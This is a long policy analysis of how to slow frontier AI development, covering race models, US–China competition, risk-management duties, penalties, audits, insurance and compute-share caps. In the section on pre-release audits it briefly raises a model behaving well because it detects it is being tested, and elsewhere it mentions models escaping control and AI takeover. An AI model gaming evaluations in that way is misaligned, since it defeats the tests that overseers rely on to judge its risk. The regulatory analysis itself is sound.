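The effect of a law would depend on the level of hazard. At high hazard, it may be unnecessary. In the middle range, it could move the companies from racing to pacing, which they would then have their own reasons to maintain. At low hazard, both companies would resist it because racing is more profitable for them. The case for a law in that range would rest on harm to everyone else, which Fudenberg and Koh leave out of the companies' calculations.

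This is the most serious theoretical challenge to the view that only regulation can slow a race. But it assumes that both companies know where the safety level lies and agree that going past it could ruin them. Real developers disagree on both points. There are also more than two of them, and each additional company makes a refusal more likely.

### What rivals know about each other

The threat of a renewed race deters cheating only if rivals notice the cheating in time. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a company develops AI models internally and reveals them only after a fixed lag. During the lag, a developer that cheats can build a lead that it keeps even after its rival responds. In the middle range of hazard, pacing therefore survives only if the lag is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access to a developer's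 internal work, could shorten the lag. A reporting duty could therefore slow a race without setting a speed limit, if competitors learn the relevant facts.

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), leads to the opposite advice. Each team chooses a safety level once, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. The more a team dislikes the idea of a rival succeeding, the more safety it gives up.

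In this model, information about capability raises the risk of disaster. Suppose two teams consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and capability varies over a range twice as wide as the advantage from abandoning safety altogether. The formulas then give a risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if both know everything. The risk is highest with full information because a team that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead.

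The two models give different results because they differ in what competitors can do with the information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot react to each other's choices, so they can use information about the race only to judge how much safety they must sacrifice to win. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the situation of frontier developers, who release models repeatedly and adjust to one another. But Armstrong and colleagues' result is still a reason to worry about a final sprint, when a company may believe there will be no later round.

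Gan examines a more radical form of openness, in which every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. No developer can then get ahead, and each developer's research adds to the danger of everyone's models. So both distortions disappear, and developers choose the same pace as under a common rule. But real open-source releases are delayed and leave much research private. They also reach foreign developers, whom Gan leaves out.

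### Where a rule does nothing, or does harm

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) sets out most explicitly when regulation is a mistake. In its model, companies imitate whichever strategy earns most. An unsafe company works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a disaster in which it loses all its gains.

When the race is short and the final prize dominates, companies that are all unsafe each win their share s times as quickly but lose it with probability p. They are therefore collectively better off unsafe whenever p is below 1 − 1/s. An individual company has an even stronger incentive to be unsafe, because it can take the whole prize from a safe rival. Unsafe behaviour therefore spreads in such a race unless p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s).

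If unsafe companies are one and a half times as fast, the thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Between them, companies end up behaving unsafely, which leaves them all worse off, and regulation helps. Above 78 per cent, companies choose safety anyway, so a rule has no effect. Han and colleagues conclude that below 33 per cent a rule does harm by slowing valuable innovation. In a long race, where everyday earnings matter more than the final prize, companies can be too careful, and policy should then encourage risk-taking.

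The harmful case does not apply easily to frontier AI. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the average payoff of the companies in the race. Even when they let a disaster hurt other competitors, they do not count harm to anyone outside the race. Most victims of the catastrophes that frontier laws address would be outsiders, so a probability of disaster far below 33 per cent could justify a rule.

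Companies can also be too cautious when each waits to learn from the other's deployment. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies deciding whether to deploy a new AI now or test it first. At moderate risk, the advantage of being first pushes them to deploy too early. At somewhat higher risk, each may prefer to let the other go first, so fewer deploy than would be best for the two together. At very high risk, neither deploys, whether or not they coordinate. Choi and colleagues assume, however, that a company can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further harm. This assumption is more realistic for a faulty chatbot than for a model that has escaped its developer's control.

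The design of a rule can also make it counterproductive. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of competitors. With few companies, extra resources can reduce the risk because developers can do more safety work, so a cap on total compute could increase it. A compute-share cap, which limits only the fraction used for capability research, avoids much of this problem because it leaves the rest available for safety.

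In most of the models, adding competitors usually increases the danger. In Gan's calibration, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racers, 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. Han and colleagues find that additional competitors widen the range in which regulation helps. Armstrong and colleagues note an exception when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking. Adding teams then makes a low-capability winner less likely, and such winners are the most tempted to cut corners.

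### When a limit stops at the border

A national rule may not reach every developer. Suppose two of the three developers in Gan's model follow the common rule while the third, abroad, continues at full speed. The average hazard is then about 0.50, which implies a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 per cent if all three comply. Almost all the remaining danger comes from the developer outside the rule.

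Opponents of regulation also fear losing the lead over China. Anthropic argues in *2028* that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this would be enormously advantageous. It proposes tightening controls on advanced chips and preventing Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. A domestic speed limit would use up some of that lead.

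Supporters of a limit reply that it would slow foreign developers too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. The lead the regulating country needs depends on how much its delay also slows foreign developers. If a foreign developer loses half a month for every month of delay at home, a 12-month delay uses up six months of lead.

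| Delay at home | Lead needed if no delay passes abroad | Lead needed if half passes abroad | Lead needed if three quarters passes abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (halving capability research) | 4 months | 2 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 51 months (Gan's full common rule) | 51 months | 26 months | 13 months |

Estimates of the actual lead vary. Brookings puts the best Chinese models behind American ones by "several months or more". Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy that accepts a gap of one to two years, and argues that the gap would be four to five years without smuggled chips and stolen advances. A six-month lead would survive a one-year delay only if Chinese developers were also delayed by at least six months. No plausible lead would survive Gan's full common rule without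 extensive copying or an international agreement.

The argument's weakest estimate is how much AI progress passes abroad. An analysis in War on the Rocks acknowledges that it would be hard to quantify how much of China's progress comes from distillation. It adds that the United States controls about three quarters of the world's high-end AI compute and China 15 per cent, so Chinese developers can do less of the trial and error needed to find new capabilities themselves. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions whether copying explains most Chinese advances, because researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. That share shows a capacity for independent work, but not how much of that work is at the frontier.

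Copying can bring a follower up to the leader but not past it, so slowing the leader does less to slow the follower as the gap closes. Policies that protect the lead can also weaken this effect. If the United States stopped distillation and theft completely, its lead would probably grow, but slowing American models would no longer slow Chinese ones through those channels.

Some critics question whether a lead is worth protecting. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two per cent in thirteen months, and argues that countries should not give up lasting safety for such a brief advantage. A writer in Lawfare similarly expects AI capabilities to spread faster than the weapons of earlier arms races did, and a temporary lead to bring little reward. But test scores don't measure how many months one country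 is ahead, and a lead of a few months could matter much more late in a takeoff, when capabilities grow fastest.

The remaining reply is that rival states regulate too. China has required security assessments for many public generative AI services since 2023, but these rules mainly govern what companies offer to the public, not how fast they train models. Brookings reports that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy rather than reach AGI, which suggests they may be less eager to race. Neither point shows that China would match an American speed limit. Abiri himself observes that fear of falling behind has held back domestic regulation and limited international coordination to declarations of principle.

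Fudenberg and Koh think their results may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If so, mutual restraint would require each side to detect quickly when the other speeds up. Researchers at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommend that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying compliance, before either side has agreed to a limit.

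## Theory of risk-management duties: why a developer would comply, and with what effect

A duty to assess and reduce risk slows a company in a race less than a limit on the pace of development would, because much of the work can be done alongside development. The duty is also harder to enforce. An inspector could measure how many chips a developer uses for capability research, but only people inside the company know how hard a team looked for a danger and what managers did about its findings. The case for such duties therefore depends on whether a company has reason to do this work well when outsiders see so little of it.

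### How a duty could change a company's conduct

A duty can set a minimum standard, inform outsiders, make neglect expensive, or create roles and procedures inside the company that catch problems. These mechanisms rely on different assumptions about the company, so they fail in different circumstances.

A minimum standard helps most when a company would like to be careful but fears that a less careful rival will overtake it. Ayobami (2025), in *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, points to a clause in the version of Anthropic's safety policy then in force. The clause let the company lower its safeguards if a rival reached, or nearly reached, a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards. A standard that also bound the rival would remove the reason for the clause. As in Gan's model, a developer loses much less from a delay if its rivals are delayed too. But a safety standard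 would not delay every company equally, because companies discover problems at different times.

The standard also has to measure the right thing. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on using race as an input to an AI system. The system can still discriminate through postcodes that correlate with race, and the ban can stop developers from checking whether it does. Similarly, a standard that tested only a model's knowledge of biological weapons could miss a model that has little such knowledge but is good at finding information.

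Disclosure depends on someone outside the company reading a report, understanding it and having some way to respond. Customers can leave, investors can demand changes, and injured people can sue. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common in an industry, so a published risk-management standard can carry legal weight even where it is voluntary. A company that documented a danger and then ignored it would have trouble defending itself. That gives the company a reason to deal with the danger, but also a reason not to document it. Disclosure is weakest when a product serves its customers well but endangers everyone else, because the people with the most influence over the company then have the least reason to object.

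A law might require a developer to name a safety officer, obtain formal sign-off before a release, or give staff a channel to raise concerns. Such rules assume that a company's leaders would act on a danger if they knew about it. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, contrast this approach with the older one of treating companies as "black boxes" that respond in a calculated way to the risk of penalties. Safety managers at American companies have told researchers that supervisors cooperate more readily when told that the law requires a change. A duty could therefore strengthen a developer's safety team in internal arguments, even if no regulator ever visits. It achieves little if the safety officer cannot stop a release, or if the leaders understand the danger and go ahead anyway.

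### When a penalty is large enough

Penalties are meant for companies that would otherwise go ahead. The simplest theory of deterrence, which Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, traces back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, treats compliance as a comparison of costs. A company complies if

C < p × (F + R)

C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the regulator detects a breach, F is the penalty, and R is the business the company would lose if the breach became known.

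For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, a $1 million fine, the most that California can impose for one violation, is less than a day's revenue. Suppose a thorough set of tests costs $2 million, and the regulator catches half of the companies that skip it. The expected fine is $500,000, so skipping the tests pays unless exposure would also cost the company at least $3 million in lost business. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $15 million, which raises the expected fine to $7.5 million. Testing would then be cheaper as long as the chance of detection stayed above about 13 per cent.

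If the cost of delaying a product grows with the company, only a fine linked to turnover keeps pace. Such a fine would do little to deter a young company with a powerful model and few sales, so a fixed alternative, such as the EU's €15 million, is useful.

Neither type of fine would reliably persuade a company to withhold a finished model. In Gan's race, a month's delay costs a developer 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff, or $275 million if it expects $10 billion. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, the fine and the lost business would together have to exceed $550 million to deter the company from releasing on time, which is more than a year's sales for a company with $500 million in revenue. Fines of the present size can make testing and reporting worthwhile, but a regulator that wants to keep a dangerous model off the market needs the power to block it.

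The penalty also has to be for failing to take a precaution rather than for causing the disaster, because a company that causes $100 billion of damage cannot pay for it, and a fine after the event does nothing for the victims.

Scholz now thinks that simple deterrence theory explains only a small, though important, part of how companies behave. The theory assumes that companies are fully informed, that the law defines misconduct clearly, that penalties are the main reason to obey, and that regulators enforce the law as well as their resources allow. His research on American workplaces did not fit these assumptions. Safety improved after inspectors imposed penalties, but the size of the penalty made little difference, at least within the normal range. Scholz and Wayne Gray suggest that inspections drew managers' attention to risks they had overlooked, which the managers then fixed because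 accidents are expensive.

If AI developers behave similarly, hiring more inspectors would do more good than raising fines. But the size of the penalty probably matters more for AI than it did in those workplaces. A factory owner pays for many of the factory's accidents, while most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on outsiders, so a developer that learns of a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster has less reason of its own to respond.

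### Why companies break rules

Interviews with American regulators and companies in the late 1970s suggested three explanations for violations. A calculating company breaks a rule when doing so is profitable, a principled company breaks a rule it considers unreasonable, and an incompetent company means to comply but manages itself badly. Regulators respond to the first with deterrence, the second with negotiation and the third with education, and the wrong response can make the problem worse.

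For example, three developers might each release a model without a required test. The first wanted to launch before a competitor. The second's researchers believe that the test measures nothing useful and have designed a better one. At the third, engineers retrained the model after the test, and nobody told the safety team. A heavy fine is appropriate for the first developer, but it could make the second hostile to the regulator and unwilling to do more than the rules strictly require. The third needs a procedure that requires a new test whenever a model is retrained.

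A different kind of law also suits each type of company. Specific rules with frequent inspections leave a calculating company few gaps to exploit. A general principle, or a duty to write and justify its own plan, lets a principled company argue for using its own, better test. An incompetent company gains most from required procedures and from officials who can show it what other companies do.

A single developer may fit all three descriptions, with sceptical researchers, ambitious executives and an overstretched compliance team, so a regulator needs several tools. Scholz recommends cooperating at first, overlooking minor breaches by companies that do well on the important risks, and escalating when a company takes advantage. This requires a range of penalties, including a very large one that the regulator rarely uses. The strategy works only while both sides expect to deal with each other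 often enough in future to make cheating unattractive. A developer that believes it will permanently win the race within months might not be deterred by what the regulator could do next year.

### Rules, principles and plans

The table takes one danger, that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and compares what different laws might require.

| Design | What the developer must do | What the regulator must be able to do | How a developer could obey without reducing the risk |
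|---|---|---|---|
| Specific rule | Run a named test and withhold any model above a stated score | Choose a good test and keep it up to date | Train the model to score well on that test |
| General principle | Ensure that the model gives no serious help with such weapons | Judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough | Interpret "serious" generously |
| Duty to write and follow a plan | Set out how it will find and limit the danger, then do so | Judge the plan and check that the company follows it | Write an undemanding plan |
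| Continuing supervision | Let officials see the work as it happens and respond to their concerns | Hire people who understand what they see | Win the officials over |
| Safety case or audit before release | Show that the risk is below a stated level | Assess the evidence and refuse approval | Use the dangerous model internally without releasing it |

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares the first two designs. Specific rules give companies certainty and are cheaper to enforce, but they quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to new circumstances but leave companies less certain and cost more to enforce. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies apply them, and moving towards rules as knowledge improves.

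Their recommendation assumes that safety practices are still immature, and that developers are best placed to improve them but have incentives that differ from the public interest. It also assumes that regulators know too little to write detailed rules but enough to judge whether a company's practices are adequate. Regulators' ability to judge adequacy is the most important assumption, because if they cannot tell good practice from bad, each company is left to judge its own compliance with a principle. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

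A duty to write and follow a plan lies between these two. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) explains when it makes sense. If a regulator can easily measure the harm, as with emissions from a chimney, it should set a limit and let companies decide how to meet it. If companies are alike and their technology is stable, it can prescribe the technology. If the harm is hard to measure and companies differ or their technology is changing, it can require companies to study and manage their own risks.

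Frontier AI meets the first part of this test, because nobody can measure a small chance of catastrophe the way they measure smoke. It less clearly meets the second, because the laws described here cover a handful of companies that train similar models for similar customers. Coglianese and Crum argue that AI is too varied for fixed rules, but they are describing a wider range of uses, including driving cars, recommending videos and screening job applicants. The better argument for plans here is that AI changes quickly, so a rule written for last year's chatbots might barely apply to thousands of agents working together.

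### When a company would rather not look

Coglianese and Lazer divide compliance with a planning duty into two decisions, whether to investigate a risk properly and whether to carry out the resulting recommendations. Their example shows how penalizing firms for not carrying out the recommendations can discourage them from investigating properly.

Suppose a company sees a 10 per cent chance that a study will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company will pay for it if it costs less than that. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the study reveals a measure that benefits only the public, which the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on. The average value of the study to the company then falls to minus $100,000, so the company won't do it, and the public also loses the improvement the company would have made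 voluntarily.

If finding a dangerous capability in a model triggers an expensive duty, an AI developer can save money by testing less thoroughly. A law that penalises developers only for ignoring known dangers could therefore leave them knowing less. To prevent this, the law must also require them to look for dangers, and the regulator must be able to tell a serious search from a token one.

How much enforcement each step needs depends on the company's own interests. A duty to plan can be enough on its own if planning tends to uncover measures that pay for themselves. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals, for example, requires factories to look for ways of using less, but not to adopt them. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Some AI safety work also benefits the company, since a model that ignores instructions annoys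 customers as well as endangering the public. But a company gains no such benefit from withholding a profitable model because of a remote danger to outsiders. Coglianese and Lazer think that most problems need enforcement at both steps.

### Watching from the inside

A written plan shows what a company intended at one moment. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills instead proposes continuing supervision, modelled on bank supervision. Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview staff at every level and examine new products before launch. They can also choose how to respond to what they learn, from giving informal advice to requiring changes.

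For AI, Wills would bar companies from certain activities unless they submit to supervision. One such activity might be training a model with more than a set amount of compute. Officials would begin by collecting regular reports and spreading good practice between developers. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a release, require changes or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. They could also learn about powerful models that a company uses internally and has not announced, which a rule that applies only at release would not cover.

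Supervision makes it harder for developers to avoid looking for risks, because an official can ask why a test was so easy. It also requires more from the state than any other form of regulation. Developers pay far more than governments do, so the regulator may struggle to hire people who understand the work, and those it hires may become too friendly with a possible future employer. Supervisors with broad discretion can make arbitrary decisions, and their files would be an attractive target for hackers. Wills thinks careful design can manage these problems, but the hiring problem is hard to solve that way when a few companies employ so many of the experts.

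Embedded evaluators could supply some of this expertise. They can see failed tests as well as published ones, and notice when a company changes a model after testing it. This raises p, the chance of detection in the deterrence calculation. But evaluators have no authority to act on what they learn, and if the developer chooses the evaluator, pays it and can end its access, the evaluator has a reason to soften its criticism.

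A law could separate these roles by letting the evaluator report directly to a regulator, barring the developer from dismissing it for an unwelcome finding, and leaving release decisions to officials. The developer would then have more reason to hide problems, so the law would also need to protect staff who speak to the evaluator.

### Permission before release

A mandatory safety case requires a company to show that a model's risk is below a stated level before releasing it. Under an ordinary duty, a regulator that wants to stop a release must show that the company did something wrong. The safety case reverses this burden of proof, so weak evidence counts against release. Even a company that cares only about profit then has a reason to pay for better safety evidence, because it cannot sell the model without that evidence.

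This kind of approval differs from the reviews that *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes, in which an outsider assesses whether a company follows its own framework. Like the Illinois audits, such reviews cannot stop a dangerous model that the company's framework permits. A pre-release audit can stop one, but only if someone other than the company sets the standard.

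Ayobami proposes that the regulator define common risk levels through examples of what a model can do, and attach a fixed consequence to each. At the third of his four levels, where a model can do the work of an entry-level AI researcher, the developer could not deploy the model without safeguards that reduce the risk to medium. If the developer expected a model to reach the fourth level before the next round of tests, it would have to stop development until it had suitable safeguards. Common levels would prevent two companies from reaching opposite conclusions about similar models.

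An audit's protection depends on how often it errs. Suppose ten of every 100 models are dangerous, and an audit catches 80 per cent of the dangerous ones but also wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the safe ones. It blocks eight dangerous models and nine safe ones. The dangerous share of models that reach the market falls from 10 to 2.4 per cent, but more than half of the blocked models are safe, and their developers will press for an easier test. If a company can commission three independent audits and submit only the best, a dangerous model's chance of approval rises from 20 to 49 per cent, so a law should not let developers pick the most favourable auditor.

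Nobody knows these error rates for catastrophic risks, which is the harder problem. A model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, and an approval based on such a test could make everyone less careful. An audit before release also comes too late if the danger arises during training or internal use. Ayobami's stop on development at the fourth level addresses this in principle, but it requires the company to predict what the next stage of training will produce.

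If the regulator often refused approval, safety cases would also work through the delay pathway, and the length of the delay would depend on how quickly developers could produce convincing evidence. Such a delay would be more flexible than a fixed pause, but only if the regulator could recognise convincing evidence.

### When a higher standard adds little

Companies can also respond to a safety duty by relying on one another. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a provider that trains an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with chatbots. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost these firms money. Both the provider and the firms can reduce accidents by paying for more safety training.

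The safety of a finished product is k + n^ρ, where k is the amount of safety training the firm does and n is the amount the provider does. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training transfers imperfectly to each firm's task. Each firm has a target level of safety, k_m, beyond which more training would cost the firm more than it saves by preventing accidents. The firm adds just enough training to reach the target, and none if the provider's training already reaches it.

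For example, suppose the target is 100 and ρ is one half, so the provider's contribution is the square root of its training.

| Safety training by the provider | Provider's contribution | What each firm adds | Safety of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 units | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 2,500 units (required by law) | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 22,500 units (required by law) | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The first legal requirement raises the provider's contribution to safety more than sixfold, but the product is no safer and the firms save money. Total safety never falls in Tsoy's model, but it rises only when the provider's contribution alone exceeds what the firms would have aimed for. In an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, weak regulation could reduce safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

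A standard for the finished product works differently. If the law requires a safety level of 90, nothing changes, because the firms already reach 100. If it requires 120, they add more safety, and the provider does at least as much for safety as before. But too strict a standard may lead firms to stop using AI, and too strict a duty on the provider could drive it out of the market.

The result about low standards assumes that companies' incentives stay the same. If safety training became more expensive or accidents less costly, and firms lowered their own target to 70, a standard of 90 would start to constrain them. Writing current practice into law can therefore protect against a later decline, even though it improves nothing when it takes effect.

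Tsoy's results apply to ordinary accidents. He assumes perfect enforcement and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. For catastrophes, extra precaution by the provider probably displaces less precaution by firms. A travel agency, for example, spends nothing on preventing its chatbot's underlying model from helping to build a weapon, so it has no such spending to cut when the provider does more.

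### When insurance would make developers more careful

A law could also require developers to buy insurance, which would give insurers a financial reason to check on them. But insurance can also create moral hazard, where a company takes less care because it no longer pays for its accidents. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

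A risk-management duty can improve safety most when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. A precaution that costs $20 million a year and halves the risk would reduce expected damage by $50 million a year, but it would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $5 million, so the developer would not take it.

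If the developer were fully insured at a premium equal to the expected damage, the precaution would cut the premium from $100 million to $50 million, and the developer would adopt it. But this works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has taken the precaution. If the insurer charges $100 million either way, the precaution saves the developer nothing, and the developer has less incentive to take it than with no insurance.

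Trout gives several other reasons why AI developers may take too little care, including competition for market share and the overconfidence of a young industry. He expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm people other than customers, because market forces already discourage companies from selling products that harm their customers.

Trout favours a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. A general requirement to buy insurance would not be enough, because insurers that compete for business may underprice the risk, and some have encouraged clients to comply only on paper or hide information. Under the narrow mandate, one specialised insurer would cover the few major developers, ideally as a mutual, which its policyholders own. Each developer would then have a stake in its rivals' safety. The mandate would forbid a developer to use a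 captive, an insurer that it owns itself, because the premium would stay within the company.

Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. The main difficulty with insurance is pricing a disaster that has never happened. An insurer that cannot estimate the risk cannot reward a company for reducing it, and no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes. Insurance could strengthen precautions against damage in the tens of billions, but a regulator would still have to deal with anything larger.

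### Vague plans and paperwork

Critics of laws that make companies follow their own plans argue that these laws reward vagueness. A company can clearly break a promise to stop training when a model reaches a given score, but not a promise to take "appropriate measures". Penalties for breaking the plan therefore fall mainly on companies that made clear promises, which gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) has already found commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

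One answer is for the law to specify what a plan must contain. Coglianese and Lazer compare the Massachusetts law, which requires little more than a reasonable effort, with federal rules on chemical accidents, which list the situations that operating instructions must cover, from first start-up to emergency shutdown. More detailed requirements make a plan easier to check, but too much detail turns them back into fixed rules.

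A regulator can also approve plans in advance. Canada does this for fish processors, while the United States, which has fewer resources for the task, checks their plans afterwards. Coglianese and Lazer note that prior approval becomes too expensive when a law covers many sites. This objection has little force for frontier AI because there are few developers, although each plan would take more expertise to judge than a fish processor's does.

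The regulator could instead set the test and leave the method to the company. Ayobami describes how American banks designed their own stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis. Since then, the Federal Reserve has supplied the scenarios, and banks may still use their own models to estimate the effects. An AI regulator could similarly specify the threats that every developer must assess. All of these remedies need someone to check the results, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that there are still no standardised external audits of developers' compliance with their frameworks.

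The other common objection is that paperwork takes people away from safety work. If a developer assigns five of its 50 safety researchers to writing reports, it loses a tenth of its safety research. For the duty to lower risk overall, the reports have to reduce risk by more than that research would have. Hiring compliance staff only partly helps, because a useful report on a model's dangers requires someone who understands those dangers.

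But some of the paperwork requires safety work, because a company cannot describe how a model might fail without investigating it. Coglianese and Lazer argue that compulsory planning can lead managers to find improvements they would not otherwise have looked for. *Catastrophic Liability* goes further, claiming that better documentation can both improve safety and reduce costs. That is plausible for a record that keeps a team from repeating a mistake, but much less plausible for a third version of the same report in another state's format. Supervisors with discretion could drop questions that produce nothing useful, but if a statute fixes the list, companies have to keep answering them until a legislature changes the law.

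## Ways to limit speed, and how much delay they would bring

A government that wants to slow AI development has to limit something that inspectors can check. Nobody can directly observe how close a company is to a dangerous capability, so proposals limit something related to it, such as the compute used for research, the quality of the trained model, or the models that researchers may use in their own work. A company may then stay within the limit and advance just as fast by other means.

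### How fast development is now

The closest look at a developer's current speed is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number.

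AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" the earlier rate, with high uncertainty, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative about risk, because the material could help other developers speed up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration can continue. He adds that Anthropic's released models alone could fit a single jump followed by steady progress. The acceleration becomes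 clear only when unreleased models are included, so a regulator that tested only released models would notice it late.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated from Anthropic's research data and expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027.

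In a public risk report in August 2026, Anthropic described the boost that AI gave its research as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If a law imposed a heavy burden at a factor of two, a company at 1.97 would have good reason to dispute small differences in the estimate.

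### Capping the share of compute for capability research

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, proposes a compute-share cap and a way to enforce it, Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures. A company would log every job on its chips and convert the usage of different chips into a common unit. AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability research and everything else. The company would then publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

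In one example, a hypothetical company spends 64 per cent of its compute on capability research, 19 per cent on serving customers, 4 per cent on classifiers that check for misuse and 4 per cent on other research, and leaves 7 per cent idle. After reallocation, the share for capability research falls to 19 per cent, while the share for serving customers rises to 51 per cent and the shares for classifiers and other research rise to 11 per cent each.

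A developer could evade the cap by hiding chips or by labelling research as something else. It could, for instance, sell AI services to an affiliate that does the research and passes back the results. Larsen and Dean accept that capability research is hard to define precisely, and they count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This closes a loophole but also puts some useful safety research under the cap. Work on making models follow instructions more reliably would probably have to compete with ordinary capability research for the same small share.

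Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build ever more capable successors, by a year. Gan's equation for capability growth offers a way to test this. If a developer needs the same total amount of research with or without the cap, then

e^(aT) − 1 = (64/15)^ε × (e^(aT₀) − 1)

T₀ is the time in years to the intelligence explosion without the cap, and T is the time with it. The exponent ε measures how strongly research speed depends on compute, and a is ε times the natural logarithm of the yearly growth in compute. The speed-up from better AI cancels out because it depends on the capability level, not the date.

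The delay is a year if T₀ is 18 months, Gan's ε is one half, and compute grows 2.2-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives for OpenAI. Larsen and Dean may have used different inputs. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the reference case | Delay from a 15% cap |
|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Intelligence explosion 24 months away | 14 months |
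| Intelligence explosion 12 months away | 9 months |
| Intelligence explosion 6 months away | 5 months |
| Compute grows fourfold a year, as Gan assumes | 9 months |
| Capability research would have used 50% of compute, not 64% | 10 months |
| Research depends more on compute (ε = 0.7) | 15 months |
| Research depends less on compute (ε = 0.3) | 8 months |
| The company passes off another 10% of its compute as something else | 7 months |

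A year's delay is plausible, but most of these changes shorten it. Cheating shortens it especially, because under a low cap even a little hidden compute adds a lot to the research budget. A company that disguised a tenth of its compute would recover about two fifths of the lost time. The auditor's access therefore matters about as much as the level of the cap.

Larsen and Dean think a year would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to prepare a more durable arrangement. The chips that accumulated under the cap would create an overhang when the cap ended.

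### Requiring a minimum for safety and for customers

Instead of a cap, Lifland and colleagues would set minimums: at least 70 per cent of a company's compute would serve outside customers, and at least 25 per cent would go to safety research. That would leave at most 5 per cent for capability research, which would add a delay of about 15 months in Gan's calibration. The safety minimum alone would add a much shorter delay, because racing developers in Gan's model respond to one by moving compute from customers to capability research.

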